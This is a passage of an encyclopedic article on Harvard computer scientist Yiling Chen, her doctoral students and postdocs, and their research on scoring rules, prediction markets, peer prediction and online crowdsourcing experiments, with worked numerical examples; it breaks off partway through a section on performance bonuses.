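# Yiling Chen's students and postdocs and their work on eliciting truthful information, crowdsourcing, human-AI decisions and fairness

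## Chen's students and postdocs and the ideas they share

Yiling Chen is a computer scientist at Harvard University who works on information elicitation, the design of payments or rules that give people an incentive to report truthfully what they know. She studied economics at Renmin and Tsinghua universities in Beijing, then earned a doctorate in information sciences at Pennsylvania State University in 2005. Her dissertation was about markets that pool scattered information to help people make decisions. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Yiling Chen* lists its title and her advisers, Chao-Hsien Chu and Tracy Mullen, but wrongly gives her university as the University of Pennsylvania; the biography in ECGI 2026's *Invited Speakers* correctly gives it as Pennsylvania State. After two years at Yahoo Research in New York, Chen joined Harvard as an assistant professor in 2008. She became a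 full professor in 2015 and is now Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science.

Chen has also helped run the conferences where this research appears. According to ECGI 2026, she has been a program co-chair, who shares responsibility for deciding which papers to accept, at four conferences. Two were on economics and computing, the Conference on Web and Internet Economics (WINE) in 2013 and the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC), the field's main meeting, in 2016. The others were HCOMP in 2018, a conference on crowdsourcing (dividing work into small paid tasks for many people online), and AAAI in 2023, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. In 2026 she was an invited speaker at ECGI in Rome, alongside the computer scientists Nika Haghtalab and Éva Tardos.

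### Doctoral students

At least eleven people have completed doctorates with Chen. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists ten, from 2013 to 2022, and Tao Lin, who names Chen as his adviser in his *CV*, finished in 2025. Most of the first positions below for graduates up to 2017 come from the Harvard EconCS Group's *People*, a list from about 2020 of Harvard's researchers in economics and computer science. A dash marks an unconfirmed position.

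| Year | Graduate | Subject | First post | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Michael Ruberry | Prediction markets | – | – |
| 2014 | Xi Alice Gao | Eliciting and combining noisy information | Postdoc, University of British Columbia | Assistant professor (teaching stream), University of Toronto |
| 2015 | Andrew Mao | Online experiments | Postdoc, Microsoft Research New York | – |
| 2016 | Bo Waggoner | Acquiring information from strategic sources | Postdoc, University of Pennsylvania | Associate professor, University of Colorado Boulder |
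| 2017 | Ming Yin | Crowdsourcing and human behaviour | Postdoc, Microsoft Research New York | Associate professor, Purdue University |
| 2020 | Ben Green | Algorithms in government and criminal justice | Fellow, Michigan Society of Fellows | Assistant professor, University of Michigan |
| 2022 | Lily Hu | Algorithmic fairness | – | Assistant professor of philosophy, Yale University |
| 2022 | Chara Podimata | People who adapt to learning algorithms | Postdoc, UC Berkeley | Assistant professor, MIT Sloan |
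| 2022 | Juntao Wang | Combining forecasts | – | – |
| 2022 | Shuran Zheng | Elicitation without verification | – | – |
| 2025 | Tao Lin | Machine learning and incentives | Postdoc, Microsoft Research | Assistant professor, Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen (announced for 2026) |

The current posts in the last column come mainly from employers' profiles: CU Boulder's *Waggoner, Bo*, Purdue University's *Ming Yin*, the University of Michigan School of Information's *Ben Green* and MIT Sloan's *Chara Podimata*. Hu's comes from an undated author biography, Phenomenal World's *Lily Hu*, and Lin's from Microsoft Research's *Tao Lin*, which lists the Shenzhen job as a future appointment. All seven posts are at universities. This probably overstates how academic the group is, because universities publish staff profiles and companies mostly do not, so graduates who went into industry are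 harder to trace.

Waggoner has stayed closest to Chen's original subject. His thesis, *Acquiring and Aggregating Information from Strategic Sources* (2016), dealt with mechanisms that buy data or beliefs from people who may have reasons to misreport them, and he still works on prediction markets and the pooling of information. According to Gao's CV, Gao was a postdoc with Kevin Leyton-Brown in British Columbia, then a lecturer at the University of Waterloo for five years, and then moved to Toronto. The CV lists Gao's current research interests as computer science education, procrastination and peer evaluation. Peer evaluation is related to Chen's original subject, since students who grade one another also need a reason to grade honestly.

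Others moved from theory to studying people. Mao worked on tools for this research. *TurkServer* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) presented a system for online experiments in which participants take part at the same time or return over a longer period. Yin studies how people understand and trust intelligent systems. Green earned his doctorate in applied mathematics, with a secondary field in science, technology and society, and went straight to the Ford School, a school of public policy, whose *Meet our new faculty* (2020) records his three-year fellowship. Hu wrote two Harvard dissertations, both dated 2022 in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Lily Hu*. Chen supervised *Dynamics of Algorithmic Fairness*, and the philosopher Ned Hall supervised *Causation in the Social World*, the one Hu's later career has followed.

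Two of the eleven received honorable mentions for the Doctoral Dissertation Award from SIGecom, the professional society for economics and computation, Gao for 2014 and Waggoner for 2016. The top prize in both years went to MIT graduates. Chen has sat on the award committee, but SIGecom does not say when she served, so it is unclear whether she was a member in either year.

Safwan Hossain was still a doctoral student in early 2026, working with Chen on strategic behaviour and incentives in machine learning, according to Hossain's homepage. Sadie Zhao also names Chen as adviser in *Hi, I'm Sadie :)* and describes work on computing equilibria in markets. Yanchen Jiang names two advisers, Chen and the Harvard computer scientist David Parkes, but an undated and probably earlier list from the Harvard EconCS Group names only Parkes.

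### Postdocs

Chen's postdocs are harder to identify because several professors belong to the Harvard EconCS Group and its lists of postdocs don't include hosts. The group's older list of twenty former postdocs includes Yang Liu, Haifeng Xu, Goran Radanovic, Rafael Frongillo and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan. All five work on subjects near Chen's, and any of them may have come to Harvard to work with her, but they may also have come to work with Parkes or another colleague. CU Boulder's profile *Rafael Frongillo* mentions a postdoc at Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society but doesn't name a host either.

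Joint papers do not establish who supervised whom a decade ago either. Chen published with both Liu and Xu in 2024, years after they had left Harvard for faculty jobs. The paper with Liu grew out of an internship that Lin did under Liu at the technology company ByteDance, so it is evidence of a continuing collaboration.

Jessie Finocchiaro held a National Science Foundation fellowship at Harvard with Chen as host, according to Finocchiaro's biography. Finocchiaro had earned a doctorate at Boulder under Frongillo, who now leads the CU Boulder *Algorithmic Economics Group* with Waggoner. A student of Chen's also went to teach at Boulder, so people have moved in both directions between the two universities.

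### Scoring rules, prediction markets and peer prediction

Three devices recur in the group's work. The definitions here follow *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, Frongillo and Waggoner's 2024 survey of research on all three. The numerical examples are illustrations.

A proper scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster by comparing forecast and outcome, so that reporting one's true probability maximises expected pay. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7. The rule pays one dollar minus the squared gap between the forecast *r* and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. The forecaster's expected pay is

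1 − 0.7(1 − *r*)² − 0.3*r*² = 0.79 − (*r* − 0.7)².

The right-hand side is largest when *r* is exactly 0.7, and any other report lowers expected pay by the square of its distance from 0.7. An honest forecaster expects 79 cents, one who hedges at 0.5 expects 75, and one who claims certainty expects 70. If the rule subtracted the gap without squaring it, expected pay would be 0.3 + 0.4*r*, and the forecaster would do best to report that rain was certain.

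Many other formulas have the same property, including the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Other rules reward truthful reports of a single feature of a forecast, such as its average, but Frongillo and Waggoner stress that no such rule exists for some features, such as the variance, a measure of how widely the outcomes spread. A person certain that the answer is 0 and a person certain that it is 1 both have a variance of zero, so a rule for the variance would have to make "zero" the best report for both. Because expected pay is an average over outcomes, "zero" would then also be the best report for someone who thinks 0 and 1 equally likely, even though that person's variance is above zero. The solution is to ask for the average and the average of the squares, and to calculate the variance from them.

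A prediction market extends the idea to a group. People trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event, and the price serves as the group's forecast. If a contract costs 60 cents and pays one dollar when a candidate wins, a trader who puts the chance at 70 per cent expects to make ten cents by buying it. Such purchases push the price up, so it comes to reflect the trader's information.

In a market with few traders, someone with information may find nobody to trade with. In 2003, the economist Robin Hanson proposed solving this with an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price. It amounts to a scoring rule that traders share. Each trader may change the current forecast, and receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Under the squared rule above, a trader who moves the forecast from 0.6 to 0.7 gains 7 cents if the candidate wins and loses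 13 cents otherwise. A trader who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to gain one cent from this move, more than from any other, so a person who trades only once should move the forecast to their true belief. The operator pays out the last score minus the first in total, because the intermediate scores cancel. If the market opens at 0.5, the operator can lose at most 25 cents, however many people trade.

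Both methods need an outcome to check against. Often there is none, or none that is practical to verify, as when people are asked whether a restaurant is pleasant or a photograph is offensive. Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes for such questions that scores a person's report against other people's reports. The idea came from outside Chen's group. Drazen Prelec published a related method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004, and Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser gave the field its name in a 2005 paper on eliciting honest feedback.

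Paying two people when their reports agree can fail to elicit the truth. Suppose that 80 per cent of restaurants are good, and that 90 per cent of diners enjoy their meal at a good restaurant and 40 per cent at a poor one. Someone who has just had a bad meal should suspect that the restaurant is poor, but there is still a 60 per cent chance that another diner enjoyed the food. A diner who is paid for agreement will therefore report a good meal.

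Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed turning each report into a forecast of the other person's report, and paying for that forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, the operator reads "bad" as a forecast of 0.6 that the other diner will say "good", and reads "good" as a forecast of 0.85. These are the beliefs a diner would hold after a bad meal and a good meal. The diner with the bad meal now expects 76 cents from telling the truth and about 70 from lying, and the diner with the good meal expects about 87 and 81.

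The weakness of this scheme is that the operator must know all the probabilities beforehand. Prelec's method avoids this by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then rewarding answers that prove more common than the group predicted. Suppose 60 per cent of diners at a poor restaurant have a bad meal. These diners predict that 40 per cent of the others will answer "bad", the remaining diners predict 15 per cent, and the average prediction is 30 per cent. "Bad" is twice as common as predicted, so the people who gave that answer earn the bonus.

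Under both methods, honesty is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. The diner with the bad meal should tell the truth if the other diner does. But a game can have several equilibria, and some are uninformative, meaning that people's reports don't depend on what they know. Suppose both diners say "good" whatever they ate. Under the scoring scheme, each earns about 98 cents, and one who switched to "bad" would earn 84, so neither has a reason to change. Honest diners average 85 cents, so in this example two people who ignore their meals earn more than two who report them truthfully.

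## Proofs about when people can be paid to tell the truth

A person who trades only once in a prediction market should move the forecast to their true belief. Most traders can trade again, though, and may gain by hiding information the first time. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) worked out when traders do this.

### Traders who rush and traders who wait

Chen and Waggoner call a piece of information a signal and measure its value by how much it improves a decision. *V*(*A*) is the payoff a person expects after seeing signal *A* and making the best choice available. Under the squared rule from the previous section, a person whose belief is *p* expects 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) dollars, which is 75 cents when *p* is 0.5 and one dollar when *p* is 0 or 1.

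Two signals are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. In symbols, *A* and *B* are substitutes if

*V*(*A*′ and *B*) − *V*(*A*′) ≥ *V*(*A* and *B*) − *V*(*A*)

for every *A*′ that reveals only part of *A*, including versions of *A* blurred with random noise. For complements the inequality points the other way. The definition has to cover partial and blurred versions because a trader can reveal information in those forms too.

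Suppose Alice and Bob see the same coin toss and trade in a market on whether it landed heads. The forecast opens at 0.5. Whoever trades first earns 25 cents, and the other's information is then worth nothing, so both should reveal what they know immediately.

Now suppose Alice and Bob each see a different fair coin, and the market asks whether the two coins differ (the exclusive-or of two bits). Neither trader can learn anything about the answer from one coin, but the two coins together determine it. If Alice revealed her coin, for example by moving the forecast to 0.51 for heads and 0.49 for tails, Bob could work out the answer and collect about 25 cents. Neither trader wants to go first, so the market can close at 0.5 even though the traders jointly know the answer.

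The gain from waiting is easier to see if each coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The chance that the coins differ is then 0.48, and seeing one coin moves it to 0.4 or 0.6. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. If she trades honestly in her first turn, she expects to earn about 1 cent, and Bob, who can infer her coin from her forecast, expects to earn 24 cents. If she stays silent, Bob expects to earn the 1 cent, and Alice, who can then infer his coin from his forecast, expects to earn the 24 cents.

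The general argument works the same way. Bob has only one turn, so he trades honestly, and Alice can combine his information with hers at the end. Whatever she does first, the two of them together expect to earn *V*(*A* and *B*) minus the value of knowing nothing. Bob's share is at most *V*(*A*′ and *B*) − *V*(*A*′), where *A*′ is whatever Alice revealed on her first turn. She keeps the rest, so she wants Bob's share to be small. With substitutes she therefore reveals everything on her first turn, and with complements she reveals nothing.

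Chen and Waggoner proved this for any number of traders and any order of trading. If the signals are strict substitutes, then in every equilibrium each trader reveals everything before the next new trader's first turn. If the signals are strict complements, traders hold back as long as they can in equilibria where they also respond sensibly to unexpected moves. The converses also hold. For example, when signals are not substitutes, some order of trading has no equilibrium in which everyone reveals their information this early.

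The theorems also require that each signal add information to the others and that different combinations of signals give different forecasts. Two views of the same coin fail the first requirement, and the exclusive-or fails the second because two heads and two tails give the same answer. Both examples are therefore extreme versions of the pattern and fall just outside the theorems.

Chen and Waggoner suggest that, for a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes, while temperature and dew point are complements because rain is likely when the two are close. They showed that in general no scoring rule turns every set of signals into substitutes, so a market operator who does not know whether traders' signals are substitutes or complements cannot guarantee that traders will reveal their information early.

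### Scoring forecasts against a noisy stand-in

All of this assumes that the market operator eventually learns the outcome. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2018) asked what an operator can do with only an unreliable substitute, such as another person's opinion.

Suppose the stand-in says "yes" 20 per cent of the time when the true answer is no, and "no" 30 per cent of the time when the true answer is yes. A forecaster who believes the chance of yes is 0.8 expects the stand-in to say "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the operator applied an ordinary scoring rule to the stand-in, this forecaster would do best to report 0.6.

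Liu and colleagues corrected the score instead, with a method borrowed from research on training machine-learning systems with mislabelled data. Let *S*(*p*, 1) and *S*(*p*, 0) be the ordinary scores of forecast *p* when the answer is yes and no. Let *e*₀ be the error rate when the true answer is no, and *e*₁ the error rate when it is yes. The operator pays

*R*(*p*, 1) = [(1 − *e*₀) *S*(*p*, 1) − *e*₁ *S*(*p*, 0)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

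if the stand-in says "yes", and

*R*(*p*, 0) = [(1 − *e*₁) *S*(*p*, 0) − *e*₀ *S*(*p*, 1)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

if it says "no".

Under the squared rule, a forecast of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the answer is yes and 0.36 if it is no. The corrected scores are

*R*(0.8, 1) = (0.8 × 0.96 − 0.3 × 0.36) / 0.5 = 1.32

*R*(0.8, 0) = (0.7 × 0.36 − 0.2 × 0.96) / 0.5 = 0.12.

When the true answer is yes, the stand-in is also yes 70 per cent of the time, and the average payment is 0.7 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.96. When the true answer is no, the average is 0.2 × 1.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.36. The forecaster would have earned the same scores if scored against the true answer, so an honest forecast of 0.8 is again the best one.

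The correction makes payments depend more on luck. Here the gap between the good and the bad score doubles, from 0.6 to 1.2, and it grows without limit as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1. When the sum is exactly 1, the stand-in is unrelated to the truth and no formula can correct for the errors.

An operator rarely knows the error rates, so Liu and colleagues estimate them from how often people agree. For each question the operator takes forecasts from three people and turns each one into a random "yes" or "no", so that a forecast of 0.7 becomes "yes" with probability 0.7. Over many questions the operator counts how often one such answer is "yes", how often two are both "yes", and how often all three are. If *m* is the share of questions whose true answer is yes, these frequencies should equal

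*m*(1 − *e*₁) + (1 − *m*)*e*₀

*m*(1 − *e*₁)² + (1 − *m*)*e*₀²

*m*(1 − *e*₁)³ + (1 − *m*)*e*₀³.

This gives three equations for three unknowns. With the error rates above and *m* = 0.6, a single answer is "yes" 50 per cent of the time, two answers are both "yes" 31 per cent of the time, and three answers are all "yes" 20.9 per cent of the time. If the answers had nothing to do with the truth, two answers would both be "yes" only 25 per cent of the time.

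The equations have a second, mirror-image solution, in which 40 per cent of true answers are yes and people are usually wrong (*e*₀ = 0.7 and *e*₁ = 0.8). To rule it out, the operator must also know whether more or fewer than half of the true answers are yes. For example, a journal editor may know that most of the journal's findings hold up without knowing which ones do.

Given this fact and unlimited questions and forecasters, the scheme has a stronger guarantee than the equilibria described in the previous section, because honesty is a forecaster's best policy whatever the others do, as long as their average forecast carries some information about the truth. If everyone else always says "yes", the error rates sum to 1 and the operator pays nothing. Liu and colleagues also proved a version for finite numbers of questions and people.

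The proof assumes that the questions are similar and independent of one another, and that each person uses the same strategy on all of them. The most demanding assumption is that people's errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose all the forecasters read the same article and copy its conclusion with complete confidence. Their answers always match, so the equations estimate both error rates as zero, and the operator pays people for repeating the article's conclusion even when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues argue that if people shared side information like this, no scheme could elicit honest forecasts without access to the truth.

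Surrogate scoring suits scientific claims because nobody will retest most of them, and *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a forecasting project that applied it to such claims. When a few answers can be checked, an ordinary proper scoring rule is a simpler option. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that such a rule still rewards honesty if there is only a chance that someone will check the answer. An operator who can retest a few randomly chosen claims could pay on those alone.

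### What several similar questions make possible

Surrogate scoring works because people answer many questions. In *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) studied how much asking many questions can help. In their model, the operator knows only that the true relationship between people's information belongs to some set of possibilities. A problem is solvable if a single payment rule makes honesty a strict equilibrium for every possibility in the set, meaning that anyone who lies while others are honest expects to be paid less.

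In the restaurant example from the previous section, paying two diners for agreement failed because a diner who had a bad meal still expected the other to say "good". A scheme that Victor Shnayder and colleagues published in 2016 also compares one diner's answer about a restaurant with the other's answer about a different restaurant. With two possible answers, each diner gains a point for agreeing with the other about the same restaurant and loses one for disagreeing. When the answers are about different restaurants, each diner loses a point for agreeing and gains one for disagreeing.

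A diner who had a bad meal thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other diner also disliked this restaurant, compared with 20 per cent for a restaurant picked at random. She therefore earns 0.4 points on average if she says "bad" and loses 0.4 if she says "good". Over all meals, honest diners average 0.16 points per question, while two who always say "good" earn zero. The operator only needs to know that one diner's bad meal makes it more likely that another diner had a bad meal at the same restaurant.

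Zheng and colleagues proved that the operator cannot do without that piece of knowledge. Suppose Alice's "high" goes with Bob's "high" in one world, and the labels on Alice's information are swapped in another. An honest Alice in either world produces the same pattern of reports as an Alice who swaps her answers in the other. Honesty is strictly best in a given world only if the operator pays more for the honest pattern from that world than for the honest pattern from the other. If both worlds are possible, no payment rule can meet this condition in both, however many questions Alice answers.

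Zheng and colleagues' other results mostly concern scoring mechanisms, which pay for each of a person's answers separately but may compare it with other people's answers to every question. They found the exact condition under which such a mechanism exists when the number of possible reports is finite. If the frequency of other people's answers is held fixed, a person's beliefs about those answers can be drawn as points on a map, which the payment rule divides into regions, one for each report. Expected pay is an average, so it changes linearly across the map and the borders between regions must be straight. The condition requires that all the beliefs that should lead to the same report fall inside a single region, and that the borders move only in a restricted way as the frequency of other people's answers changes. The scheme for the two restaurants meets this condition.

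When the outcome can be checked, an operator can ask for only the average of a forecast, such as expected inflation, and reward honesty. Zheng and colleagues proved that this is impossible when the operator instead pays two people based on each other's answers, if their errors are independent and the operator is even slightly unsure how accurate they are. The operator must then ask for something equivalent to the whole forecast. Two people can hold the same belief about what a peer will say and yet have different averages in mind, so a payment based on the peer's answer would reward both for giving the same average. The result matters only with three or more possible outcomes, because the average of a yes-or-no forecast is enough to work out the whole forecast.

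Asking for the whole forecast also has a limit, because the other people's information must be able to distinguish all the outcomes. If inflation could be low, medium or high and the only peer has a yes-or-no signal, no scoring mechanism works, because two possible signals cannot distinguish three outcomes. Two such peers can be enough, since their signals have four possible combinations. If the operator knows how likely each outcome was to begin with, a mechanism that Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck proposed in 2018 works whenever the peers' information can distinguish all the outcomes, so no other scoring mechanism could solve more problems of this kind.

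### Markets that settle themselves

Some questions come alone, such as what a particular policy would do to mortality. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market for them. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and make their own. After each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns

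*r* log(*q*/*q*′) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*′)),

where *q* is the trader's forecast, *q*′ the forecast just before it and *r* the final one. This is Hanson's shared scoring rule with the final forecast in place of the outcome.

Paying people to match someone else's forecast normally gives them a reason to misreport. If the other person will not see your report, you can earn more by shading it towards what everyone already believes, as when a diner hides a bad meal at a restaurant most people expect to be good. If the other person will see it, you can earn more by exaggerating, because that pushes their forecast towards certainty.

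Srinivasan and colleagues let the final trader see everything and rely on having many later traders to remove the second temptation. Each later trader brings independent information, and together they reduce the effect of one person's exaggeration. Suppose that every trader has a yes-or-no signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. The upper limit on how far one false report can shift the expected final forecast then falls by about 8 per cent with each later trader. If yes and no were equally likely at the start, the paper's formula guarantees that honesty is strictly best for anyone with at least 14 traders after them. The uninformative equilibrium, in which nobody moves the forecast, still exists, but it is unattractive because nobody paid by the payment formula earns anything.

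The guarantee assumes that traders share the same starting beliefs, reason perfectly about one another and have information that is independent given the truth. Whether the result is a market in the usual sense is also debatable. A trader who is right when everyone else is wrong loses money, because the outcome is never observed, whereas in an ordinary prediction market that trader would make money once the event happened. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the design as equivalent to a peer prediction scheme in which people report in sequence, although they also show how to recast it as trade in securities.

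### Information richer than yes or no

Most of these proofs assume that each person's information takes one of a few values. But a diner can enjoy a meal to any degree, and if a form offers only "good" and "bad", the diner has to decide how good a meal must be to count as "good". Research from 2025 on this setting found that truthful equilibria can vanish or become unstable.

A small example shows both problems. Meal scores follow a bell curve with average 0, and a diner whose meal scored *x* expects another diner's to score about *x*/2. The operator pays diners when their answers agree. If the other diner says "good" above a cut-off *t*, the best reply is to say "good" only when *x*/2 exceeds *t*, which means a cut-off of 2*t*. If the form asks people to say "good" only for meals above 1, the best reply to an honest diner is a cut-off of 2, the best reply to that is 4, and so on until everyone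 says "bad". A cut-off of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, but if one diner moves to 0.1, the other should move to 0.2, and the cut-offs keep rising as before.

The scheme that compares two restaurants has a different weakness, because diners end up answering a question other than the one on the form. In the same example, with scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, if other diners use a cut-off of 1, a diner's best reply is a cut-off of about 0.27, and the best reply to that is about 0.07. Their cut-offs settle near 0 whatever the form asked. This equilibrium is stable, and their answers still carry information.

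### The reverse problem

In the work described so far, an uninformed operator designs payments for people who know something. In 2025 and 2026, Lin, Hossain and Chen studied the reverse problem, in which an informed party decides what to tell someone who will then act. Economists call this information design.

Suppose that 30 per cent of a seller's products are good, and a buyer purchases only if the chance of a good one is at least half. If the seller says nothing, the buyer never buys. If the seller reveals which products are good, the buyer purchases 30 per cent of the time. The seller can instead commit to a policy, and truthfully announce it, of recommending every good product and three in seven of the bad ones. The seller then recommends 60 per cent of products, and exactly half of those are good. A buyer who understands the policy still follows the advice, so the seller sells twice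 as much as under full disclosure.

The calculation treats a recommendation as a label whose meaning depends only on how often the seller uses it for good and bad products. Lin, Hossain and Chen also studied communication through language models, where the informed party must choose the wording as well. The standard theory treats two descriptions as interchangeable if the seller uses them equally often for the same products, but a buyer may find one more persuasive.

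## Tests of payment schemes on workers, forecasters and language models

Under peer prediction, two diners who always say "good" can earn more than two who report honestly on their meals. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues, including Chen, tested whether real people would find such an equilibrium. The study was the first controlled online experiment with a peer prediction scheme.

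### The candy game

Gao and colleagues recruited 3,533 workers, including those in a pilot, from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The main experiment had 1,988 players, each playing a child trick-or-treating on Halloween. The children visit one of two houses, each equally likely, without knowing which. M&M's make up 20 per cent of the candies at house A and 70 per cent at house B, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one candy, and a clown then pays the children according to what they all claim to have received. The instructions made clear that players could claim either candy, because Mechanical Turk workers often expect punishment for misreporting.

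In four of the five treatments, groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. Everyone received one dollar plus their average payment per round. In the first treatment, the payment depended on the player's own claim and that of one other player, chosen at random:

| | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
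|---|---|---|
| Player claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Player claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the others are honest, a player with M&M's expects about 92 cents from telling the truth and 67 from lying, and a player with gummy bears expects about 90 and 57. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, with an average payment of 91 cents. But each player earns $1.50 if everyone claims M&M's whatever they received. This is also an equilibrium, because anyone who switched to claiming gummy bears would earn 30 cents. Always claiming gummy bears is another equilibrium, and pays each player $1.20.

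Gao and colleagues could see each player's candy and claim but not the player's strategy. A player who receives M&M's and claims M&M's may be honest or may claim M&M's every time. The researchers therefore inferred strategies with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unobserved state produces the observed behaviour and can change from one round to the next. The state was the player's strategy, described by the chance of claiming M&M's after receiving M&M's and the chance of claiming them after receiving gummy bears. Perfect honesty would be 1 and 0. The researchers estimated four strategies from the first treatment's data, specifying none of them in advance: close to honesty (0.99 and 0.04), close to always claiming M&M's (1.00 and 0.99), mostly claiming gummy bears, and a mixture. Players typically kept a strategy for about ten rounds.

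The model assumes that players change strategy regardless of what the others did, which is unrealistic in a game about coordination. But a simpler method that compared each player's claims directly with the equilibrium strategies gave almost the same results.

In the first treatment, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8 per cent to about 46 per cent. A third of players used this strategy throughout, and another third switched to it. About 5 per cent of games ended with all players reporting honestly. The table compares all five treatments.

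| Treatment | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that ended in coordinated claims | Players honest throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. M&M's pay best | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on M&M's | about 15% |
| 2. Both candies pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | – |
| 3. Unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5% | 20% |
| 4. Unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | 16% |
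| 5. Flat pay, playing alone | $0.90 | $0.90 | – | about 67% |

The second treatment removed the obvious choice between the two candies, but many groups still settled on gummy bears, which make up 55 per cent of candies overall. Some players said in the exit survey that they did this deliberately.

The third and fourth treatments discouraged unanimous claims by basing each payment on the claims of all three other players. Coordination largely disappeared, but no game ended with everyone honest. In the third treatment, more than half the players used a strategy close to random, perhaps because the payment table was hard to follow.

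Under the fourth treatment's payment table, a player with gummy bears had very little reason to be honest, even though honest groups earned more than three times as much as unanimous ones. If the other three players told the truth, that player could expect about 39 cents from honesty and 37 from claiming M&M's. By the end, 26 per cent of players were claiming M&M's whatever they received.

Two-thirds of players on flat pay were honest in every round. Gao and colleagues concluded that peer prediction may do harm where telling the truth is as easy as acting strategically. But the players on flat pay also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so some of the difference may come from playing in a group.

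### Replies to the experiment

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) pointed out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that reporting a candy takes little effort. They added that players learned only the payoffs, whereas someone running a real survey would encourage people to be honest.

Effort matters because a person who labels images or researches a forecast can save time by guessing, and a flat fee gives them no financial reason to do better. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. Lehmann describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee in which information did take work. Participants had to identify the true one of two boxes. They could draw marbles from it as evidence, but each draw required an extra unpaid task. People whose pay depended on others' answers did more of these tasks than people on a flat fee, but fewer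 than people whose pay depended on the correct answer. The extra effort also made their answers more accurate.

In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014), Faltings, Pu and colleagues objected that the candy experiment was a repeated game, very different from normal online work. In their own experiment, workers counted the cameras, phones and similar devices in a photograph of a crowd. The correct answer was 34, but some workers first read that such images contained 60 devices on average. This raised their answers, so without a bonus the average answer was wrong by 5.6.

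Some workers were offered a 4-cent bonus if their count was within one of another worker's. They could all have collected it by answering 60, but their average error was only 3.3. Faltings and colleagues also tested the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for matching on an answer that is less common in earlier data. It paid 1 cent for matching near 60 and 6 cents for matching elsewhere. The average error fell to 0.8, which was a clear improvement on no bonus, but the advantage over the simpler matching bonus was less certain (*p* = 0.06). The scheme requires the operator to know which answer people are biased towards.

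These results are compatible with those of the candy game. Players in that game chose between two claims and could watch one another over many rounds, while the workers counting devices could give any number and did not see each other's answers. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) also note that it is harder to coordinate on one answer when many are possible. They consider the candy experiment compelling evidence that uninformative equilibria matter in practice.

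They responded by changing the payments. They extended the comparison between two restaurants, described earlier, to questions with more than two possible answers. Under their scheme, no set of strategies pays more on average than honesty, and any strategy that ignores a person's information pays less. Kong and colleagues studied a single question with two possible answers. They modified the original scheme and chose the scoring rule so that the honest equilibrium pays more than every other, provided that the two answers are not equally likely at the outset.

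Both designs still allow uninformative equilibria but make them less profitable. The candy experiment gives some reason to doubt that this is enough, since players did not become honest when unanimous claims stopped paying well. But it is weak evidence against the newer schemes, because it used older payment rules and, in the fourth treatment, honesty barely paid for most candies.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes and concluded that the evidence for their effect on honesty was limited and generally weak. In many supposed tests of Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, the experimenters never explained the scheme to participants and said only that honest answers would earn the most. This assurance seems to work whatever formula determines the payments. In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. A small payment for each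 recognised name led people to say they recognised more of the invented names, but the assurance almost eliminated this effect.

Explaining the formula also has problems. When Faltings and colleagues used a simplified Bayesian truth serum, average errors ranged from 7 to 12 devices, and the share of workers who found the task difficult rose from 9 to 28.5 per cent. Lehmann recommends simpler schemes partly because they would be easier to test.

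### Bonuses for work that can be checked

Confusion about payment matters less when an employer can check the work and pay a bonus for doing it well. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, studied how the size of such a bonus affects quality. Each Mechanical Turk worker did two tasks of the same kind. In one experiment, workers clicked alternating buttons for three minutes and earned the bonus for more than 400 correct clicks. In the other, they looked for five differences between two pictures and earned the bonus for finding all five.

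Each task paid 1 cent plus a possible bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. The bonus stayed the same across both tasks for four groups, rose from 4 cents for three, and fell to 4 cents for three. After excluding workers who misremembered whether their bonus had changed, Yin and colleagues had 100 workers in each group of each experiment.

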